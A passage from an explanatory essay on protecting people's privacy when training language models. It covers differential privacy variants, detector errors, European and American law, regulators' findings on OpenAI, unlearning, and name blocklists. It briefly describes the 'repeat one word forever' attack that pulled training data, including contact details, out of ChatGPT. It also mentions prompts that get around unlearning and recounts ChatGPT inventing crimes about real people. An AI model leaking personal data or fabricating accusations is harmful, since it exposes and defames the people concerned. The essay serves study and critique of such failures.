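| Redaction, then reweighted DP-SGD | 22.6 | 216,000 |
| DP-SGD only | 27.1 | 390,000 |

The reweighted method took 1.3 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 20.3 for *Just Fine-tune Twice*. This is promising, but Yu and colleagues assumed for the reweighted stage that the detector had labelled the number correctly. The reported ε, below 2.58, covers the removal of a whole record only in the stages that add noise. Removing a record would also change the redacted text used in the earlier stage, which adds no noise, so the guarantee does not cover whole records across the full procedure.

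*SA-ADP* (2025) instead varies the noise, using levels of 0.51 to 1.00 for tokens that its software classifies as highly sensitive and 0.01 to 0.50 for the rest. The software searches for personal information such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, and scores each item partly by how easily it can be linked to someone. Such software is more likely to find the senator's address than a remark that she "won't be well enough to finish her term".

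Whether a method appears to succeed also depends on which tokens are labelled sensitive. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) measures privacy only on sensitive tokens and usefulness only on non-sensitive ones. It finds that measuring over all tokens makes privacy risks seem to arise earlier in training than they do, because a model gets better at predicting ordinary words well before it memorises secrets. A senator could use the same approach to check whether a model has learned her votes without memorising her diagnosis.

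### Making every copy part of one unit

*Element Level Differential Privacy* (Asi, Duchi and Javidbakht, 2019) addresses repetition directly. It divides possible data into groups called elements, such as particular words or websites. Neighbouring datasets differ in one person's data for one element, however many items that includes, so fifty messages in which one person says "Hello!" count as one unit.

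The people in their definition are contributors, and their tests covered item-frequency statistics and several prediction models, including neural networks. A developer could adapt the idea to subjects by treating everything about the senator's health as one element and everything about her home as another. The developer could then combine the gradients of all 40 posts before clipping them, much as user-level DP does with one contributor's records, and the diagnosis would get ε = 1 instead of 40.

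But every vote would also be an element. Suppose the 50,000 articles cover 500 bills, with 100 articles on each. The model could learn that she is a senator, because this appears in all 500 elements. But at ε = 1, its answer about how she voted on a particular bill would be correct at most 73% of the time if both votes were equally likely and the other data gave no clue. (This is lower than the earlier limit of 82% for a yes-or-no question because neighbouring datasets can now contain opposite votes, instead of one of them lacking the information.) To let the model learn the votes, the developer would have to exempt those elements. Asi and colleagues also place each item in exactly one element, which doesn't work for an article that discusses both a vote and the diagnosis.

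*Blowfish Privacy* (He, Machanavajjhala and Ding, 2013) provides a more flexible way to choose what to hide. The method applies to a table with one row per person. A *policy graph* connects pairs of possible rows that an observer should not be able to tell apart. For a table of senators, the developer could connect rows that differ only in diagnosis or address. Neighbouring datasets would then always contain the same votes, so an algorithm could publish the votes without noise.

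The graph can also hide part of a fact. It could connect all addresses within one state but none across state lines, so the model may learn which state the senator lives in but not her street. If it instead connected only nearby addresses, those further apart would get weaker protection, because the ε values add up along the path between them. *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026), which applies these policies to synthetic data, gives the guarantee for a path of ℓ connections as ℓε. With ε = 0.1 per connection, two houses 30 connections apart would have ε = 3.

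Changing one diagnosis changes one row in a table but 40 posts in a collection of text, so a developer who wanted to use Blowfish for text would first have to work out which passages depend on each table entry.

### Protecting a statement instead of a record

Blowfish is a simpler version of *Pufferfish*, a framework by Kifer and Machanavajjhala, who had earlier raised the objection about correlated records. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) lists its three ingredients: a set of possible secrets, pairs of secrets that an attacker should not be able to distinguish, and a set of assumptions about how the data came about. For the senator, one pair could be "she has the illness" and "she does not have the illness". For every assumption θ in the set and every output ω, the definition requires

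Pr[M(Data) = ω | ill, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Data) = ω | not ill, θ],

and the same with "ill" and "not ill" swapped.

This definition treats the dataset as random and compares the datasets that might exist if she were ill with those that might exist if she were not. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the number of posts. At ε = 1, an attacker whose beliefs match one of the assumptions can revise their odds of the diagnosis by a factor of at most 2.7, whether 40 or 4,000 posts repeat it.

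A serious weakness of Pufferfish is that its guarantees can fail when the same data is used for more than one release. In *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) construct a program that reveals nothing when run once but can expose the whole dataset when run twice. In the senator's case, the program would publish the real archive beside a fake one with her health status reversed, always placing the archive that describes her as ill first. A reader who considered both archives plausible could not tell which was real. If the program ran again with a new fake, the reader could identify the real archive because it would appear both times.

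This is an extreme example, but training a language model takes thousands of steps, and developers release new versions. Without a rule for adding up the privacy losses, developers would have to analyse every step and release together. Bai and colleagues prove that Pufferfish methods must satisfy additional inequalities, like those of DP, for their ε values to add up. They show how to convert DP methods into Pufferfish methods that do this, and test these on sequences of related events, not on language models.

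The conversion depends on how strongly different parts of the data are related to the secret. Suppose DP gives each of the 40 posts ε = 0.02, and nothing else in the dataset depends on the diagnosis. The guarantee for the diagnosis is then ε = 40 × 0.02 = 0.8. Articles that hint at the diagnosis would raise this total.

The table shows the protection each definition could give the senator, assuming ε = 1 for each protected unit and perfect labels.

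| Definition | Votes and speeches | Diagnosis in 40 posts | Address on one page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator as a targeted person | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Personalised budgets per record | Very large ε | ε = 1 if each post gets 0.025 | ε = 1 |
| One-sided DP | No protection | Up to ε = 40 | ε = 1 |
| Selective DP | No protection | Up to ε = 40 | ε = 1 |
| Element-level DP by topic, votes exempt | No protection | ε = 1 | ε = 1 |
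| Pufferfish | Only where they hint at a secret | ε = 1 | ε = 1 |

"No protection" in the second column is what the developer wants, since it lets the model learn the votes.

### Missed copies

A detector that recognises 90% of sensitive passages would miss four of the 40 posts on average. If its errors were independent, it would catch all 40 only 1.5% of the time. That chance would rise to 67% at 99% accuracy and 96% at 99.9%. Under subject-level DP, a missed record is still trained on with noise, but a missed post has no formal protection when the developer trains on "public" text without noise.

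Zhao, Li and Wang (2022), in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, inserted ten random six-digit numbers into the training data, 20 times each. When the detector missed some of the sensitive text, a model trained with selective DP memorised the numbers about as well as one trained without privacy protection. Shi and colleagues' 2021 experiment was slightly more favourable to selective DP. When the detector missed the secret, selective DP exposed it less than redaction did at moderate levels of training, but both methods exposed it once the model predicted text well.

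Zhao and colleagues point out that if the detector is perfect, simple redaction gives ε = 0 for the content of the secrets. Selective DP's noisy stage helps the model learn from sensitive tokens, but a developer who only wants to hide the senator's diagnosis has no reason to use it.

Their own method assumes that the detector will make mistakes:

1. Remove repeated sentences.
2. Redact everything that the main detector finds.
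3. Use a second, much more cautious detector to identify records that might still contain a secret.
4. Train on those records with DP-SGD and on the remaining ones without noise.

Suppose the main detector finds 36 of the 40 posts and the cautious one flags the other four. At ε = 1 per record, the guarantee for the diagnosis is then ε = 4 instead of 40. Removing duplicates could lower this further if the posts were identical, but the experiment removed only exact copies, so posts by 40 people telling the story in their own words would all remain. In the tests, the method kept memorisation of the inserted numbers close to zero even when the main detector missed up to half of the sensitive text.

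Zhao and colleagues also give a lower ε that accounts for the detector's average error rate. With a 10% error rate, ε = 1 becomes about 0.16. The lower figure applies to a secret that the detector may or may not have missed. If the detector did miss the senator's address, the address still has ε = 1.

Other researchers rely partly on people to find the errors. Shi and colleagues suggest checking a small part of the redacted text by hand, or estimating the error rate from small samples and adding a little noise in the first stage. They acknowledge that the second approach only estimates the privacy loss. Yu and colleagues had people check 1% of the sentences in each round of training and sent the same sentences to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Such samples can reveal common mistakes but would probably contain none of the 40 posts.

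A detector that flags more passages misses less private information but removes more public information. If it flagged every passage that mentioned both the senator and an illness, it would flag passages about her speeches on cancer research and her votes on health insurance.

### What the labels reveal

Zhao and colleagues' definition compares the real dataset with one in which a placeholder replaces the secret. It therefore protects the content of the secret, but not the fact that it existed. A model trained on 40 posts in which the senator "has been diagnosed with" a placeholder could still learn that she is ill. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the whole sentence, and perhaps the whole post.

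The list of protected facts can also reveal private information. Kearns and colleagues don't protect whether someone is a target, because their algorithm is meant to identify targets. A policy based on the private data may itself leak information, as He and colleagues warn. If a developer published a policy that protected "Senator Ruiz's neurological records", readers could guess that the senator had a neurological illness. A rule that protected every senator's health and home address would avoid this, because it would be the same whether or not any of them was ill.

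### What public records imply

Even perfect labels cannot stop people from drawing conclusions from public information. In an example from He and colleagues, there are 100 private counts, and outsiders already know the sum of the first and second, the sum of the second and third, and so on. These 99 sums do not reveal the counts on their own, but anyone who learned one count could calculate the rest. An agency that publishes each count with its own noise therefore gives outsiders 100 separate estimates of every count. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, averaging the estimates reduces it to 0.14, so rounding to the nearest whole number almost always gives the exact count.

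The articles about the senator could support a similar inference. Suppose they report missed votes, cancelled trips and a sudden interest in one rare disease, and this combination is ten times as likely if she is ill as if she is not. A reader who initially put the chance of the illness at 5% would raise it to about 34%, without seeing any of the 40 posts. One-sided and selective DP do not cover this inference because they treat the articles as public. Element-level DP with exempt votes does not cover it either.

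Pufferfish accounts for this connection if the developer's assumptions include it. If the model learns the whole combination from the articles, the odds change by a factor of ten, so ε must be at least 2.3 even if the developer deletes every post about the diagnosis. Reaching ε = 1 would require hiding some of the articles' content as well. The noise has to hide more of the data as the developer allows for more connections. Bai and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infectious disease, where one person's illness could affect everyone else's record. Only an empty dataset is then certain to contain no clue, so the algorithm would have to give nearly the same results with and without any data, which would make it useless. For the senator, a developer could hide much less, but might still have to hide part of her attendance record.

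## Who counts as a public person, and what protects people without a formal guarantee

Any definition that exempts public people or public facts requires someone to decide who and what is public, and counting records is a poor way to decide. Richard Jewell, a security guard, found a bomb in an Atlanta park during the 1996 Olympics and helped move people away before it exploded. Newspapers then reported that the FBI suspected him of planting it. The authorities cleared him three months later, but by then news outlets around the world had reported the story.

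Example-level DP protects neither a senator nor a wrongly accused guard like Jewell, because both appear in too many records. But the senator has a weaker claim to privacy, because she sought office and voters need to know what she does with it. Neither reason applies to Jewell, a murder victim's parents or a teenager in a viral video. They may appear in thousands of records and still have a strong claim to privacy.

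### Privacy and public interest in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, even information that is already public. A company that uses such data without consent usually relies on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the person's rights.

The best-known example of such weighing predates the GDPR. Mario Costeja González complained that a Google search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about auctioning his property to recover debts. In 2014, in the *Google Spain* case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove such links from the results for their name, even if the newspaper published the page lawfully and keeps it online. Privacy normally outweighs the public's interest in finding the page through the name, but it may not if the person plays a role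 in public life.

In 2019 the court ruled that a search engine asked to remove links to reports of criminal proceedings must consider how serious the offence was, how the case ended, how long ago it happened and the person's role in public life. Even if the links stay, the results must reflect the current legal position, so a page reporting an acquittal should come before one reporting the charge. In 2022 the court added that people who can show that information is manifestly inaccurate don't first need to win a case against the publisher.

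The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, uses a similar test when celebrities sue the press. It considers how well known the person is, along with whether the report contributes to a debate of general interest, how the person behaved in the past and what consequences publication had.

Journalists have more freedom under the GDPR, which requires member states to reconcile data protection with free expression, including through exemptions for journalism where necessary. In *Google Spain*, the court said that a newspaper might qualify for such an exemption but a search engine apparently would not. A company that trains a model on newspaper articles may therefore be unable to rely on the newspaper's exemption.

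These rules are hard to apply to a language model. A search engine can hide a link when someone searches for a person's name and still show it for other searches. A trained model has no links to hide or reorder, and what it learned from the report of a charge is mixed with what it learned from the report of the acquittal.

### The American public-figure test

American courts decide who is a public figure mostly in defamation cases. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public officials who sue over a false statement about their official conduct have had to prove that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The Supreme Court extended this rule to public figures in 1967, but private people usually have to prove less.

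In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the court described two main kinds of public figure. Some people are so famous or powerful that they count as public figures for all purposes. Others thrust themselves into a particular controversy and count as public figures only for that controversy. The court thought people would very rarely become public figures without any deliberate action of their own.

Publicity alone does not make someone a public figure. In 1976 the court held that Mary Alice Firestone, whose divorce had attracted wide coverage, was a private person even though she had held press conferences about it. In 1979 it reached the same conclusion about Ilya Wolston, who had been in the news in 1958 for ignoring a summons to testify about Soviet espionage. In another case that year, it said that a defendant cannot make someone a public figure by defaming them.

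In 2001 a Georgia appeals court held that Jewell was a public figure with respect to the bombing, partly because he had given interviews about it before he became a suspect. To label records by this test, a trainer would have to know the order of events and why each person spoke to the press.

American law also gives people less control over true information about themselves than European law does. In 1989 the Supreme Court threw out damages against a Florida newspaper that had printed a rape victim's full name, which it had lawfully obtained from a police report. A European court could easily weigh the same facts differently, but developers usually offer the same model in both places.

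### Regulators and language models

Regulators have disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model does not store any. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter view that December. It said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of obtaining that data from it, including through ordinary questions.

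The most detailed findings so far come from Canada. In May 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators published their *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), which examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The regulators found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information without valid consent. They rejected the idea that anyone may use whatever is on the open web, partly because people often post information about others without their knowledge. They added that revealing some facts could go beyond what even public figures reasonably expect.

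OpenAI told the investigators that ChatGPT mostly gives information about public figures and others with a significant online presence, because private people appear too rarely in the training data. It also said that personal information most likely appears in the model's replies because it is widely accessible. This is a reasonable description of the effect of repetition, but it gives little reassurance to crime victims whose names have been widely published. The regulators objected that widely available information can still be inaccurate or biased.

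The four regulators disagree about whether OpenAI has since fixed the problems. As Alberta's regulator explains in *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026), the federal office considers the matter conditionally resolved because OpenAI has retired the two models and added new safeguards. Alberta and British Columbia consider it unresolved because their laws require consent that OpenAI has not obtained and cannot obtain for scraped data. Quebec also considers the question of consent unresolved.

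European enforcement has achieved less. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. National regulators could open their own investigations before OpenAI set up its European base in Dublin, as The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* explains. Ireland's Data Protection Commission now leads on most complaints because of that base.

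Ireland's Data Protection Commission settled a complaint from someone in the Netherlands who had asked for all the personal data that OpenAI had used to train its models. According to the commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI replied that it has no index of its training data by person. It could search for a verified email address, and found no match, but it could not find every passage about the complainant. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. Without an index by person, OpenAI also could not enforce the limit on records per person that subject-level DP requires.

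### Removing data before training

Most developers do not train with DP but combine several measures that offer no formal guarantee. The simplest is to remove duplicates from the training data, as OpenAI does. This removes little useful knowledge but, as described earlier, hardly helps with the most widely copied text or with articles that report the same crime in different words.

Filtering protects people more directly. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it now uses software to find and mask personal details before training. The software uses context to distinguish private people, public figures and fictional characters. It masks a private person's name and phone number. For a public figure, it is meant to hide the home address but keep the business address. If it works as described, it hides roughly what the senator in the earlier examples would want hidden.

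In OpenAI's tests on a public benchmark, the software found 98–99% of personal details after some training on similar examples, and wrongly flagged 3–6% of text instances. Its output also closely matched human labels on 80,000 artificial chat excerpts. Neither test measured how well it protects people who appear in thousands of news articles, and the regulators could not check this themselves because OpenAI refused them access to its systems.

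Software that removes 99% of the mentions of a name still leaves many behind when the person appears often. Suppose 5,000 articles each name a crime victim ten times, and the software misses each mention independently. About 480 articles would still contain the name if the software removes 99% of mentions, and about 910 if it removes 98%.

However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the software classifies the victim as a public figure based on context, it may make the same mistake in nearly every article. It is unclear how the software makes this classification during training, but OpenAI says that when it handles requests to delete information, it generally treats people as public figures if they have a significant presence on the internet, usually a Wikipedia page. The regulators said they did not have enough evidence to judge whether this process was appropriate.

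Having a Wikipedia page is a convenient test of who counts as a public person, but it measures attention rather than a role in public life. Many victims and wrongly accused people have pages, so the test could expose someone known only for surviving a kidnapping. It could also shield a mayor who awards large contracts, because local officials often have no page.

Filtering can also remove useful information, such as who cast which vote. OpenAI says it could not remove all personal information even if it wanted to, because models need to learn how such information fits into sentences.

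### Forgetting a person, or refusing to talk about them

*Unlearning* is an attempt to remove knowledge from a model after training. One simple method trains the model to become worse at predicting text about a person, with further training on other text to limit the damage to its other abilities.

In 2024, Zhuoran Jin and colleagues tested whether several unlearning methods could make models forget 200 famous people. The models became less likely to answer direct questions about a person but still revealed facts in response to fill-in-the-blank questions or prompts designed to get around the unlearning. Removing one person without damaging knowledge of closely related subjects was also hard. Removing many people at once was harder still and could make a model break down.

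The knowledge may also remain in the parameters after a model stops using it. In the same year, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts, which restored accuracy on the others to 88% of its original level. Most of these facts were not about individual people, but a famous person's biography would not obviously be easier to erase, since its parts are closely connected and widely repeated.

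OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it cannot currently delete a person's information from a trained model. Each training step depends on all the previous ones, so the effect of one document spreads through billions of parameters, and the company has no record of which parameters each document changed. When it accepts a deletion request, it blocks the information in ChatGPT's replies and filters it out of future training.

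Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for a person's home address. During fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of refusals that people write or choose. OpenAI trains its models to withhold private or sensitive information even if it is available online and the person is well known. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-3.5 withheld such information 98% of the time and GPT-4 100%.

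These figures covered a narrow range of information. OpenAI could not measure whether the models would repeat opinions or rumours about someone, which may be what a wrongly accused person fears most. The regulators also found that GPT-4 disclosed more personal information when it could search the web than GPT-3.5 did without searching.

A model that refuses to share information still contains it, so an unusual prompt may bring it out. In late 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced text from its training data, including a real person's contact details. OpenAI has since trained its models to reduce such copying, but a new type of prompt could still extract training data.

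Too much refusal also harms the public. A model that declines every question about a politician's health would also decline to say whether the president is fit for office. But refusing to give details about public figures' relatives can protect them with little harm to the public. OpenAI promised the regulators that by November 2026 it would test a measure to make its models refuse to give the names and birth dates of public figures' underage relatives, unless the children are public figures themselves.

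### The names ChatGPT would not say

Blocking a person's name is the crudest measure here. A program outside the model checks users' questions and the model's replies for the name and stops the conversation when it appears. Unlike the other measures, this one works equally well no matter how many pages about the person the model learned from.

The public discovered the practice in late 2024, when ChatGPT users noticed that the name "David Mayer" ended their chats. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, both law professors. Willison (2024), a software developer, also listed Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. He pointed out that the block affected only the ChatGPT apps. Developers who used the same models through OpenAI's programming interface could still ask about all six people, so the models still contained any information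 they had about them, true or false.

Hood's name was probably the first on the list. He was a mayor in Australia who took legal action after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been arrested for bribery, as Deccan Herald reported. He had helped to expose the bribery. Benj Edwards, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica, wrote in a comment on Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* that OpenAI created the filter in April 2023 after settling with Hood. Turley had also complained, in his case about an invented accusation of sexual harassment.

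Blocking prevented these falsehoods, but also kept ChatGPT from giving accurate information about the same people. Residents of Hood's town could not ask it what their mayor had done in office. The blocks also affected anyone who shared a blocked name. In *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, Edwards gives the example of a teacher with a student called David Mayer, and warns that a website's owner could add a blocked name to a page to stop ChatGPT from reading it.

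A name filter also misses descriptions. Someone could ask about "the Australian mayor who was involved in the banknote bribery case", and the filter would not trigger unless the reply included his name.

OpenAI soon unblocked "David Mayer", but the other names still caused errors, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. In April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, found that ChatGPT still would not discuss Turley. It is unclear which of the original names remain blocked in late 2026, but the practice continues. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it adds names to a blocklist when it accepts a correction request and cannot fix the error another way.

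OpenAI can now also block a single detail about a public figure while letting ChatGPT discuss the rest. This might have helped with a public figure's 2024 complaint that ChatGPT kept getting their birthday wrong. At the time, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, according to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). The regulators welcomed the new method as an improvement.

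These options mainly help people whom OpenAI can identify with certainty, because it acts only if it can verify that the information belongs to the person asking, for example through an email address or phone number. People with common names may therefore get no help, although the rule also stops one Anna Schmidt from having information about another removed.

### A false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

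Hood and Turley were well documented before ChatGPT made false claims about them, but Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian father of three sons, was not. He had never held public office or attracted public attention, according to a complaint that the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed on his behalf. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison.

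None of this had happened, but the reply correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number and sex of his children. noyb argued that OpenAI had violated the GDPR's requirement to keep personal data accurate. It asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false reply and adjust the model, and suggested a fine.

The Irish regulator took over the case as lead authority, although noyb had argued that the Norwegian regulator should handle it because OpenAI's American company made the real decisions. In late November 2026, noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending, with the last update dated 30 June 2025. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, ChatGPT no longer tells the story when asked about Holmen, and noyb attributes this to ChatGPT's use of web search.

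DP would not have prevented the false accusation, because it does not distinguish true statements from false ones. If a model that had never read about Holmen would invent the same murders, the guarantee still holds. Only the correct home town and number of sons might have come from his records, so those are the only parts of the reply that subject-level DP might have made less likely.

A strong guarantee can even prevent a model from learning the truth. Suppose a model trained without any text about a certain man would falsely call him a murderer in 20% of its replies. The basic inequality works in both directions, so under subject-level DP with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a model trained on thousands of accurate articles about him would still do so at least 7.4% of the time. Reducing the rate to 1% would require an ε of at least 3.

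Accuracy therefore needs its own tests, and OpenAI has begun to publish some. Without web search, the models it tested answered questions about people correctly between 15.5% and 70% of the time. Its later model GPT-5 did much better on a different test, which asked for short biographies of notable people. With extended reasoning, its error rate was 3.7% without web search and 1.0% with it. But these tests use people who have reliable facts available about them. A model asked about someone like Holmen may have almost no information to draw on, and should usually answer that it does not know.

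More coverage does not always solve the problem. Hood's name appeared near the word "bribery" because he had helped to expose it, and heise online describes a court reporter to whom a chatbot attributed the crimes he had written about. Holmen's complaint has led to many news articles that contain both his name and the word "murder". A model trained on them may learn that the accusation was false, but if it learns only the association, it could repeat the accusation. If OpenAI masked his name in the articles or blocked it in replies, ChatGPT could not repeat the accusation under his name, but it also could not tell anyone that he was innocent.
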